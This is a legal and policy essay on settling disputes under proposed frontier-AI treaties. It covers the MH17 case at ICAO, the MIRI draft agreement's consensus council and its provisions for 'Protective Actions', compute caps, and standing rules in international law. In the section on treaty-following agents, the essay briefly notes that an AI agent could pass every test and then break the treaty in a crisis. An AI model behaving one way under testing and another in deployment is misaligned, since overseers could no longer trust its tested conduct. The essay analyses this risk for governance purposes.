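Russia's main legal argument rests on Article 89, under which the convention doesn't affect states' "freedom of action" in case of war. Russia reads this to mean that the convention didn't apply to the fighting, so the Council had nothing to decide. In response, the Council held that operations in an armed conflict don't violate Article 3 *bis* if they comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war (quoted in Pezzano, 2026, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*). The Council's exception is much narrower than Russia's, because a government has to show that its conduct was lawful under humanitarian law.

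Pezzano would go further and bar any state that started the war by aggression from relying on Article 89. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia committed aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Council's approach is more practical, but it would be hard to copy for AI. The law of war has detailed rules on what armed forces may attack, but no comparable body of law governs which AI systems a military may train.

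Most of the evidence came from two investigations in which one of the complainants had taken part. The Dutch Safety Board produced a technical report, and a Joint Investigation Team from the Netherlands, Australia, Malaysia, Belgium and Ukraine ran the criminal inquiry. The team found that Russia had supplied the Buk missile system, which probably belonged to a Russian air-defence brigade. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth.

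Russia calls the investigators biased and says that the Council should have conducted its own inquiry. It stopped taking part in the proceedings in 2024, saying that there had been no independent investigation and that the Council's majority was biased, according to Kommersant's *МИД России: Москва будет добиваться отмены решения по рейсу MH17* (2026).

The complaint about the investigators has some force, since claimants do not normally write the expert report. But Russia's own account is inconsistent. JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision* reports that Russia's application suggested separatists had captured the missile system from Ukraine. In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova referred to evidence that Ukrainian forces had fired the missile.

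On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claim "well founded in fact and in law", and on 30 June it issued a written decision with its reasons. It ordered the three governments to begin negotiating full reparation immediately, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council 17 July 2025* (2025). The Council left them to negotiate the form of the reparation. On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, in a case under a different treaty.

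### The appeal

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. According to ASIL, Russia asks the Court to declare the decision null and void, arguing that the Council had no jurisdiction in an armed conflict. Failing that, Russia disputes the standard of proof, the handling of the evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the Council's power to order what it did.

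Russia filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026. On 5 November Zakharova said the case had reached the merits stage and the Council's decision was frozen, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Prime is a Russian state outlet, but Article 86 supports her claim that the decision is frozen. More than 12 years after the crash, Russia has no enforceable duty under the Council's decision even to discuss compensation.

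The Court has never reviewed a Council decision on the merits. Foysal (2025) argues in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* that it will have to re-examine both the facts and the law, because the convention lets it reverse the Council. He still expects the Court to give some deference to the Council's view that the Dutch-led reports were reliable. He warns that without any deference, the Council proceedings would become a "warm-up exercise".

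Deference seems hard to justify on this point. Judges usually defer to a lower body because it heard the witnesses or has technical knowledge that they lack. The Council's delegates relied on other people's reports, so they were in no better position than the Court will be. The case for deference would be much stronger if the Council had sent its own investigators, as the chemical weapons organisation does.

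Russia's appeal resembles an appeal into the void at the World Trade Organization, since both stop a ruling from taking effect. But the ICJ has judges, so it will eventually decide Russia's appeal. An automatic suspension of several years would still make a ruling on a training run almost worthless. An AI treaty could extend the Chicago Convention's rule for airlines, so that orders to preserve logs or stop a run would stay in force during an appeal, while orders to pay compensation would be suspended.

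### Whether delegates can act as judges

Kirill Gevorgian, then the Russian judge at the ICJ, made the strongest criticism of the Council as a court two years before the MH17 claim. In *Declaration of Judge Gevorgian* (2020), he points out that Council members vote as their governments instruct and need not know any international law. He cites minutes from July 1971, when the Council was hearing a dispute between India and Pakistan and some delegates wanted to postpone a decision because their instructions had not arrived.

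The rest of the Court accepted much of this description. In the Qatar judgment it said that Article 84 doesn't turn the Council into "a judicial institution in the proper sense of that term", but it held that the Council could do the job the convention gave it. Another judge in that case, Franklin Berman, thought the legal status of the Council's decisions was far from clear. Under the convention, the Council shall "decide" a disagreement, but the words "final and binding" are used only for the result of an appeal.

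Lawyers still disagree about how much independence the role requires. *Fair Enough?*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, reports that some think a body with a judicial task must meet judicial standards of impartiality, while others see a political body that occasionally does something like judging. A working group that reviewed ICAO's dispute rules between 2019 and 2023 deliberately avoided the question, according to an ICAO document.

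Russia has not rejected the Council altogether, since it brought its own Article 84 case there against 37 states over the airspace closures and aviation sanctions that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A government may find a political body useful for pressing a claim even if it expects to lose there.

*Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* examines a flaw in the voting rules that the Russian case also exposes. A decision needs a majority of all Council members, but members that are parties to the dispute can't vote. When the Council had 36 members, a decision took 19 votes, so the Council couldn't decide a dispute involving 18 of them. The Council grew to 40 members on 12 June 2026, according to ATC News' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026), so a decision now takes 21 votes and a dispute involving 20 members can't be decided. A large alliance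 that brought a case together, or was accused together, could therefore prevent the Council from deciding it.

Government delegates are poorly suited to deciding whether a missile crew was acting for Russia, or whether twenty data centres carried out one training run. A council of governments whose decisions can be appealed to a court is still better than a commission in which the accused state has a veto, provided that inspectors establish the facts, as they do for the IAEA's Board, and the council has to publish its reasons. An AI treaty that used such a council should also require a majority only of the members entitled to vote, and set a minimum number who must take part, so that the council could still decide a complaint against many states at once.

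## Draft treaties for frontier AI and how they would settle disputes

Several researchers have drafted treaties for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, but no government has adopted one. The most detailed is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. The draft would halt work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every mental task, and the authors expect catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods.

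The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Parties would also have to keep AI chips in a facility open to inspection if they are in a cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article XII of this draft agreement lets a party sabotage or bomb AI facilities in another state to stop dangerous development, so a dispute could end in an attack. The draft calls such measures Protective Actions, and under Article I the dispute procedure is meant to keep unnecessary ones to a minimum. To do that, the procedure has to give a frightened government a reason to wait before attacking.

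### A council of two governments

Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council's first members are the United States and China. The Technical Body consists of specialists under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall early. The Council also approves challenge inspections and hears disputes.

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive Executive Council decisions", and a proposal fails if the members can't agree. Each member can also veto any decision of the technical body. The draft has no separate voting rule for deciding that a party has broken the agreement. If an accuser argued that a finding about past conduct isn't "proactive" and so doesn't need consensus, no other voting rule would apply, and two members who disagree couldn't form a majority anyway. MIRI's *Summary* simply describes the Council as acting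 by unanimous consensus.

According to the same summary, the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". This is hard to accept when one of its two members is accusing the other. Scher and colleagues also say the Council emulates the board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but no member of that board has a veto. The Council is much more like the consultative commission of the old arms treaties, where the accused government could block any finding.

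### From a complaint to a ruling

Under Article XI, any party can complain about any other over a suspected breach, an ambiguous situation or the misuse of Protective Actions. The complaining party doesn't have to show that the breach harmed it.

1. The complainant notifies the accused party, the Director-General and the Council.
2. The accused party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
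3. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to help adjudicate it. It can request a challenge inspection at the same time.
4. The Council shares "appropriate information" and may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

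Whether the Council's decisions were binding would depend on the remedy. An order to accept monitors or hand over chips would bind the accused party. Each government could decide for itself whether to follow a call for sanctions or a recommendation to use force, and it's sensible that none would be obliged to attack a data centre.

The last deadline is for the accused party's reply. The Council has no time limit, so a member that wanted to avoid an embarrassing vote could keep requesting technical sessions. Article XI also sets no standard of proof and provides no appeal.

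Some disputes would be about which rule applied at the time. The Director-General can change the compute cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. A training run could therefore be legal when it starts and illegal a week later. Article III doesn't cover runs already under way.

### Inspections that need the suspect's agreement

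Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus. If the United States asked to inspect a site in China, China could block the request by withholding its vote, and the United States could block a Chinese request the same way.

After approval, the inspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. Other parties may watch the site during that time, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. However, Article X doesn't order the state to preserve its records in the meantime.

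Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, so the inspected party has a second chance to obstruct the process. The technical body would help the parties keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most disputes over the choice of inspectors.

A state has to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year. That may be enough for large data centres, but 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster, according to MIRI, and a big country could have many such clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

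Much of Articles X and XI of the draft treaty comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft shortens the Convention's deadlines but reverses its most useful voting rule.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a complaint | 10 days | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in 5 days |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote against it within 12 hours | Goes ahead only if every Council member agrees; no deadline |
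| Accused state's vote on the inspection | None | A full vote if it sits on the Council |
| Longest wait for access | 120 hours after notification | 24 hours after the Council's call |
| Finding of a breach | 28 of 41 votes | Every Council member |
| International Court of Justice | If both sides consent | No provision |

The commentary on Article XI mentions that the chemical treaty encourages parties to take disputes to the Court, but Article XI does not include this. The commentary also says that the Council's recommendations could go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as they can under the chemical treaty. Article XI doesn't provide for that either, although Article XII lists an appeal to the Security Council as something to try before using force.

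### What is left for everyone else

If the United States accused Brazil of an illegal training run, the procedure could work well. Brazil would have no vote, and the Council could order it to hand over its chips if the United States and China agreed. Brazil couldn't use the procedure against either of them in the same way.

If Brazil accused the United States of breaching the treaty, Brazil would be entitled to a reply within five days and to whatever information the Council thought appropriate. The United States could then block an inspection and a finding. Under Article X, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, but other parties have no right to receive it. The Council may invite selected governments to its debates and show them sensitive material, but they can't vote.

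Brazil would also depend on the two powers for permission, because any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the facility. A Brazilian company that suspected the Americans of withholding approval to protect a competitor could ask its government to complain, but the complaint would go to a Council where the United States has a veto.

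Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accept routine and challenge inspections. Because only parties can complain under Article XI, Taiwan would have the duties of a party but could not bring a complaint.

The Council could also rewrite the procedure, because amendments take effect when its two members agree. Other parties can only suggest amendments. Russia complained that the 2018 vote on chemical weapons investigators had changed the Chemical Weapons Convention without its consent. Under this draft, the other governments would agree in advance to let the Council's members change the treaty without their consent.

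The defence of this arrangement is that the agreement needs two countries above all, and a small Council can react quickly as the technology changes. The proposal leaves open who else might join. Adding members would create a problem, however, because the Council decides by consensus and each new member could veto an inspection of itself or an ally.

### Force first, review afterwards

Article XII allows a party to take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, prohibited activities aimed at developing superintelligence. The target doesn't have to be a party to the treaty. Protective Actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and can't be a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The party taking action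 must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

Article II almost removes the need to prove that the activity is aimed at superintelligence, which would otherwise be difficult because intent is hard to prove. If someone develops AI beyond the draft's training limits without authorisation, the parties "shall" assume that the aim is superintelligence. A company that misreported a run and went slightly over the cap would therefore count as trying to build superintelligence, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would limit an attack on its data centre.

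A party doesn't have to file a complaint before it acts. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and similar measures first, but the complaint procedure isn't listed among these earlier steps. There is also an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that has found an illegal training run will nearly always think that time is short. The procedure's short deadlines are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but the draft could have required a complaint and the five-day wait in all but the most urgent cases.

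The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards. If it decides that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same remedies as for any other violation. But China and the United States can each veto the Council's findings, so China could bomb a facility in a third country and then block a finding against it. If China bombed an American facility, either country could block the finding.

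The ban on retaliation has the same flaw. Parties promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression or respond with reprisals, but only if the action met the article's requirements. A government whose data centre had been attacked would have to decide for itself whether the action met them, and it would surely decide that the attack was illegal.

The draft's appeal to self-defence is also doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed over whether a state may act before an attack, and a training run isn't an attack in any ordinary sense. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. The parties could argue that they had consented in advance to limited force on their own territory, but that argument wouldn't apply to a state that never joined.

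Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as precedents. Neither is encouraging, because UN inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after the bombing, and in November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not account for Iran's enriched uranium. Under Article XII, an action can end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped. If the strikes drive out the inspectors who would have to certify this, the action may well continue until the attacker decides it has done enough.

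### The authors' answer

Scher and colleagues don't expect Washington or Beijing to rely on the Council. Each would use its own intelligence services as well as the technical body's data to decide for itself whether the other is complying. In their commentary, they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking protective actions it thinks its security requires. They say they wrote these actions into the text because the threat of them is central to how the agreement works, and because clear conditions may prevent abuse.

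This is a fair description of how two nuclear powers would behave. Neither would let a council decide by vote whether it was in mortal danger, and a binding ruling ordering either to hand over its chips would probably go unenforced.

Each government would also know far more about the other than it did under the arms treaties. American and Chinese inspectors would be present in each other's data centres, and the parties would update their registers of chips every 90 days. According to MIRI, a facility would have to shut down if nobody could verify how its chips were being used. Whistleblowers would have a right to asylum, and punishing them would violate the treaty.

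At declared sites, the veto helps the suspicious government, because a large run can't start until both governments' inspectors approve it. When the suspected site is undeclared, the veto helps the accused government instead. Challenge inspections are meant for secret programmes, so the consensus rule does the most harm in the cases where those inspections are needed.

They also underrate how useful a finding could be to other governments. Suppose the United States accused China of a secret training run and asked Japan, India and the European Union to join in sanctions. Those governments would have to choose between the claims of two interested parties. A published report from the technical body would be better evidence, but China could veto it. The draft therefore leaves these governments much less well informed than the two powers that would need their support.

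Taking away the accused member's vote would work only if the Council had several more members, because in a Council of two the accuser would be the only judge. A simpler change would be to borrow negative consensus from trade law. The technical body's findings of fact and decisions to inspect would then stand unless the whole Council, including the accuser, voted to reject them. Sanctions and the use of force could still require consensus. Both members would have to give up their veto over the technical body's findings, and it isn't obvious that either would.

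The commentary on withdrawal also mentions two ways to make leaving the agreement harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters, or build new chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. In a dispute under the agreement, a government that had lost confidence in its rival could refuse the next licence without waiting for the Council. As with snapback, the penalty would follow from a refusal to renew, which nobody could veto. But either government could also threaten to disable much of the other's economy during a trade dispute over tariffs, so somebody would have to review a refusal within days.

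### The compute cap treaty of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a much shorter text with a similar central rule. It prohibits AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires regulation of those above 10²¹ FLOP. Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company.

Under Article XII of this treaty, the parties to a dispute are to consult and settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Any party can ask for talks, but nobody can give a binding ruling unless both sides agree. The clause is about as weak as Article 29 of the Council of Europe's convention, although this treaty imposes far stricter duties.

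The treaty does allow accusations outside that article. Parties must report individuals or groups that they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. They also agree to report suspected non-compliance, but the relevant clause doesn't specify who receives the report.

The parties leave independent fact-finding for later, promising to negotiate a protocol on admitting outside evaluators and an international agency to verify compliance. Until those talks succeeded, a complainant could cite a numerical cap but would have no neutral body to measure the training run.

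The way operations are counted towards the cap might also cause a dispute. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, a relatively precise form of arithmetic, but developers often train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time. A government could argue that none of those operations count. A court would probably reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of the treaty, but the treaty doesn't give anyone access to a court. The draft by Scher and colleagues closes this gap in its definitions by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

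### Tribunals, institutes and auditors

Other proposals would have disputes judged by a body separate from the leading powers. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an international AI tribunal alongside bodies that would regulate and research AI. The tribunal's value to a complainant would depend on its jurisdiction. It would add little to Miotti's consultations if it needed the accused state's consent in every case, but a tribunal that any party could use without that consent would go further than almost any arms treaty.

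*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, makes a broader proposal. The convention would set common aims and leave the detailed duties to separate protocols. A first protocol, on public safety and security, could create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint research laboratory and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes".

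The executive summary doesn't specify whether the mechanism's decisions would be binding or who could bring a case, but the division of labour is promising. The agency would gather the facts, the adjudicators could decide whether those facts amounted to a breach, and the council would handle the political questions. In the MIRI draft, the Council makes the final decision on all three.

The protocol might sort AI by risk, which would give adjudicators many disputes to settle. Companies could develop higher-risk systems under licence, very high-risk systems would be permitted only in the joint laboratory, and extreme risks would be prohibited until adequate safeguards existed. If Britain licensed a model that France considered fit only for the joint laboratory, a count of operations alone would not settle the dispute. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the protocol to start with a core group of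 countries and eventually apply to all of them. The adjudicators would have no authority over a government that stayed out, unless it consented.

Under the conditional AI safety treaty, a proposal associated with the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit projects above a compute threshold and could pause those with unacceptable risks. A case could begin with an ordinary audit, so no government would have to accuse another. A pause order would be both the finding and the remedy. That is quick, but a government that thought an institute had unfairly stopped one of its companies would want an independent body to review the order.

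Audits are also central to *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on 18 November. They argue that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. An independent audit could narrow a dispute considerably by giving both sides the same account of what the developer did. Someone would still need the authority to decide whether that conduct broke a treaty and what the consequence should be.

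Governments have begun to make their own proposals. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI and Singapore called for a framework convention, according to *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter essay. Germany and Singapore also wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. If Singapore's convention followed the Canadian model, its dispute procedure might come only in a later protocol, and governments could join the convention without accepting the protocol.

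### AI agents that follow treaties

Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, have proposed preventing some breaches with "treaty-following" AI agents, which would carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If an official told such an agent to set up a training run above the cap, it would refuse. Two governments that both used such agents might trust each other more, because neither could break the treaty through its agents without first replacing or altering them.

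An agent like this has to interpret the treaty in order to follow it. Suppose an official asks it to spread a project over twenty data centres, each below the cap. The agent should refuse if the work counts as one training run and agree if it counts as twenty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers must read a treaty's words in good faith, by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, but good lawyers who apply this rule still disagree.

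The simplest choice would be for the agent to accept its own government's reading of the treaty. The agent would then stop officials from breaking it by mistake, but a government that wanted to cheat could supply a convenient interpretation. If the agent interpreted the treaty itself, its reading would depend heavily on the company that trained it. An American and a Chinese agent might apply the same sentence differently, and each government would suspect the other's developer of causing the difference deliberately.

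A shared interpretation from a treaty body would be better. The MIRI draft comes close to providing one for its restrictions on AI research. A division of the technical body, with a representative from every party, would interpret the restrictions and answer researchers' questions. Agents could be required to follow its published answers and any court ruling. But because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, either could stop an interpretation it disliked from reaching the agents.

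Even an agent with the right interpretation could be deceived about the facts. If officials told it that a run would use 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap, it might have no way to discover that they planned to use three times as much. Other governments would also need proof that the agent in use was the one they had tested.

Scher and colleagues don't discuss treaty-following agents, but they raise a more basic problem. They argue that nobody can directly give an AI a particular goal or confidently predict how it will act in situations unlike its training. If they are right, an agent could follow the treaty in every test and still break it during a crisis. Governments would then argue over whether the agent's decision counted as a decision by the state that used it.

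## Who may bring a verification dispute

The MIRI draft lets any party complain about a breach without showing harm. Many treaties don't specify who may complain, in which case general international law applies.

### Injured states and everyone else

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Article 42 defines an injured state. If one state owes a duty to another individually, as under a treaty between two neighbours, any breach injures the other. If a state owes the duty to a group, a breach injures a member if it "specially affects" that member or if it radically changes the position of all the states owed the duty with respect to keeping their own obligations.

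Under Article 48, an uninjured state can complain of a breach if the duty is owed to a group it belongs to and protects a collective interest of that group. It can demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and make reparation to the injured state or to the people the duty protects, but it can't claim compensation for itself. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the violator comply. The articles leave open whether uninjured states may do the same.

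A breach of a cap on training compute would probably injure every party. The official commentary on Article 42 gives a disarmament treaty as an example, because each party limits itself only if the others do. Suppose China secretly exceeded the cap and Kenya, which trains no large models, complained. China could answer that the breach hadn't changed Kenya's position, since Kenya couldn't have used the extra compute. Kenya has the better argument, because injury under Article 42 depends on the kind of breach, not on what each party is capable of. If Kenya lost that argument, it could still complain under Article 48.

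### Belgium and The Gambia

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) first upheld a claim on this basis in *Belgium v. Senegal*. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of mass torture, had lived in Senegal since 1990. Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him in 2005 and sued in February 2009. Belgium argued that it had a special interest in the case, but the Court found that it didn't need one. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012), all parties to the Convention against Torture have a common interest in preventing torture and in bringing torturers to justice. Each party therefore owes these duties, known as obligations *erga omnes partes*, to all the others.

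Serge Sur, the judge Senegal had chosen for the case, denied that any such duty could support Belgium's claim (*Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur*). The Court nevertheless ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay or extradite him. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court, which convicted him in 2016.

Belgium had some connection to the case, because several of Habré's accusers were Belgian citizens. The Gambia had none when it sued Myanmar in November 2019 over the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar argued that only states "specially affected" could sue, and that the "most natural" one was Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. But Bangladesh had opted out of the Genocide Convention's clause that lets states bring disputes to the Court. Myanmar also warned of a "proliferation of disputes".

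The ICJ (2022) rejected these arguments by 15 votes to one. It reasoned that the victims of genocide are often citizens of the accused state, so a rule requiring a special interest would often leave no state able to sue. The same reasoning applies to a hidden training run, which may harm nobody until someone misuses the finished model or loses control of it. If a treaty required a complainant to show harm, the parties would have to wait for the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent before they could bring a case.

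The ruling also settled, at least for the Genocide Convention, whether directly affected states should have priority over others in bringing a case, a question Fernandez (2025) examines more generally. The Court held that Bangladesh's position as a directly affected state did not limit The Gambia's right to sue. An AI treaty might need a different rule. If the United States and China had privately agreed on how to end a violation, a third government's lawsuit could upset the arrangement. But if third governments could not sue, the two could agree to overlook each other's violations.

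On 19 November 2026 the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that an uninjured state may also seek restitution and compensation for the victims. Myanmar must report within two years on what it has done to provide restitution, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).

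The Gambia could not have proved its case alone. It relied heavily on UN investigators. The Court treated their factual reports as generally reliable but gave no weight to anyone else's legal conclusions (Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026)). Because Myanmar controlled much of the evidence and had not cooperated, the Court drew inferences against it more freely, but left the burden of proof on The Gambia. The six dissenting judges thought the majority had relied too much on context and had not ruled out other reasonable explanations. A state without satellites or AI laboratories would also depend on outside investigators. Its right to complain would be of little use if an AI inspectorate shared its reports only with the great powers, as the MIRI draft allows.

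Myanmar warned that disputes would proliferate, but only a few have followed. The 2022 ruling "paved the way" for South Africa's case against Israel, according to the International Bar Association's *ICJ hears Rohingya genocide allegations in case expected to set legal precedent* (2026). Canada and the Netherlands have sued Syria over torture, and Nicaragua has sued Germany over its support for Israel. There may be so few cases because they are slow and expensive. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, and in South Africa's case the last written argument is not due until May 2029.

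Neither case would have been possible against the United States or China. Both refused to let other states take them to the ICJ under the Genocide Convention or the Convention against Torture without their consent. A broad rule on standing in an AI treaty would not allow a case against them if they could opt out of the treaty's dispute clause in the same way.

### The Marshall Islands' missing dispute

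A complainant with standing can still lose if it never told the other government what its complaint was. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued nine nuclear-armed states at the ICJ for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only the cases against them went ahead.

In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because no dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The vote in the British case was eight to eight, and the President's casting vote decided it (ICJ, 2016). The Court held that the Marshall Islands had given no particulars of Britain's conduct, so Britain could not have been aware of the claim. The two states' opposing votes on UN disarmament resolutions were not enough to create a dispute either.

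Ronny Abraham, then the Court's President, thought the awareness requirement followed from earlier judgments, including the one in Belgium's case (*Declaration of President Abraham*). Vice-President Yusuf replied that the Court's case law contained no such requirement (*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*). Another dissenting judge pointed out that the Court had never before dismissed a whole case on this ground (ICJ). The dissenters have a point, since Britain certainly knew about the claim once the Marshall Islands had filed it.

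The Gambia avoided the problem by sending Myanmar a formal note a month before it sued. Myanmar did not reply, and later argued that there was no dispute because it had not opposed the claim. The Gambia objected that this would let any government block a case by staying silent, and the Court unanimously found that a dispute existed. An AI treaty could prevent this argument by stating that a dispute exists once a party has sent a written complaint and a set period, such as five days, has passed without a satisfactory answer.

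In February 2017, four months after winning the case brought by the Marshall Islands, Britain added an exclusion for nuclear weapons to its declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. This meant the Marshall Islands could not bring the same case again.

### Bananas, and a country without frontier AI

Trade law has an even looser test. In the 1990s the United States joined four Latin American countries in challenging European import rules that favoured bananas from former European colonies. The United States grew only a few bananas, mostly in Hawaii and Puerto Rico, and exported hardly any. The European Community argued that the United States therefore had no legal interest in the case.

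The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in September 1997. It found no rule requiring a legal interest, and held that governments have broad discretion to decide whether a complaint is worth bringing. It added that the United States might export bananas one day, and that European rules could affect the American market through world prices. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $191.4 million of European trade a year.

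On this reasoning, Kenya could complain about a forbidden training run in China or the United States because someone might one day use the resulting model to attack Kenyan banks. Kenya wouldn't have to show that anyone had planned such an attack.

The *Bananas* case also shows the weakness of a generous rule on standing, since companies can use governments to pursue their own disputes. American companies such as Chiquita sold Latin American bananas in Europe, and Chiquita had pressed Washington to act. An AI company could likewise persuade a government to complain about a competitor's data centre. A small state, meanwhile, may gain little from winning. Ecuador won the same case, and in 2000 the WTO authorised it to retaliate too, but it never did, because restricting European imports would have hurt Ecuador more than Europe. Kenya would also struggle to retaliate against a violation of an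 AI agreement. It could suspend its own promise not to train large models, but that would put little pressure on the violator.

A small state would therefore gain most from remedies that don't depend on its own strength, such as an order to stop the run or an automatic inspection. The treaty should also define precisely who may complain. Resolution 2231 listed the Iran deal's participants by name, but governments still disagreed about whether the United States could invoke snapback.

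### Whether inspectors should bring cases

An inspectorate would often know about a breach before any government did, and it might be willing to act when governments were afraid to. The ozone treaty's secretariat can already start a case, but the European Commission has much stronger powers. It can sue an EU member before the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings are binding, and ask the court to impose fines.

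In July 2017 the Commission sued Poland over logging in the Białowieża Forest, one of Europe's last primeval forests, so no neighbouring government had to accuse Poland itself. Felled trees can't be put back, so the Commission also asked for an interim order, and within about a week the court told Poland to stop. Poland kept cutting, citing public safety. That November the court threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day, and the disputed logging largely stopped. The final judgment, in April 2018, found that Poland had broken EU law.

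An order to pause a training run would have to come just as quickly. It would also require a court with compulsory jurisdiction, and the ICJ could not be that court because only states can bring cases there.

One objection to letting inspectors bring cases is that they may lose the cooperation they depend on. An operator would hesitate to answer an inspector's informal question if the answer could appear in a lawsuit. Inspectors might also focus on building a case and pay less attention to evidence that clears the suspect. It would help to have technical staff publish their findings and a separate official decide whether to open a case.

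That official would need protection from the governments he or she might accuse. In April 2002 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention dismissed José Bustani, the first head of its inspectorate, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States had led the campaign against him. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get his job back. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could recall the Director-General early, and few people in that position would open a case against either of them. A safer design would give the Director-General a long, non-renewable term and allow dismissal only for misconduct that an independent tribunal had confirmed.

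### Complaints from the public

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which mostly covers European and Central Asian countries, gives people rights to environmental information, a say in environmental decisions and access to courts. Any person or organisation can complain to its Compliance Committee that a government has broken the convention. They don't have to be a victim or a citizen of that country. The committee's nine members serve as individuals and can't issue a binding ruling. They reject complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and consider whether the complainant could have used a national court first.

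In its first two decades, the committee received roughly 200 complaints from members of the public, which made up nearly all of its work. Governments complained about one another only twice. Romania accused Ukraine over a canal in the Danube delta, and Lithuania accused Belarus over a nuclear power station.

A 2008 complaint showed that an advisory finding can change a powerful member's law, although slowly. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complained that the European Union made it too hard for organisations like itself to challenge EU decisions in court. The committee agreed in March 2017. When the parties met that September, the EU refused to let them endorse the finding, although they had routinely endorsed earlier findings. The parties postponed the decision. The EU amended its law in 2021, and the parties endorsed the finding that October, almost 13 years after the complaint.

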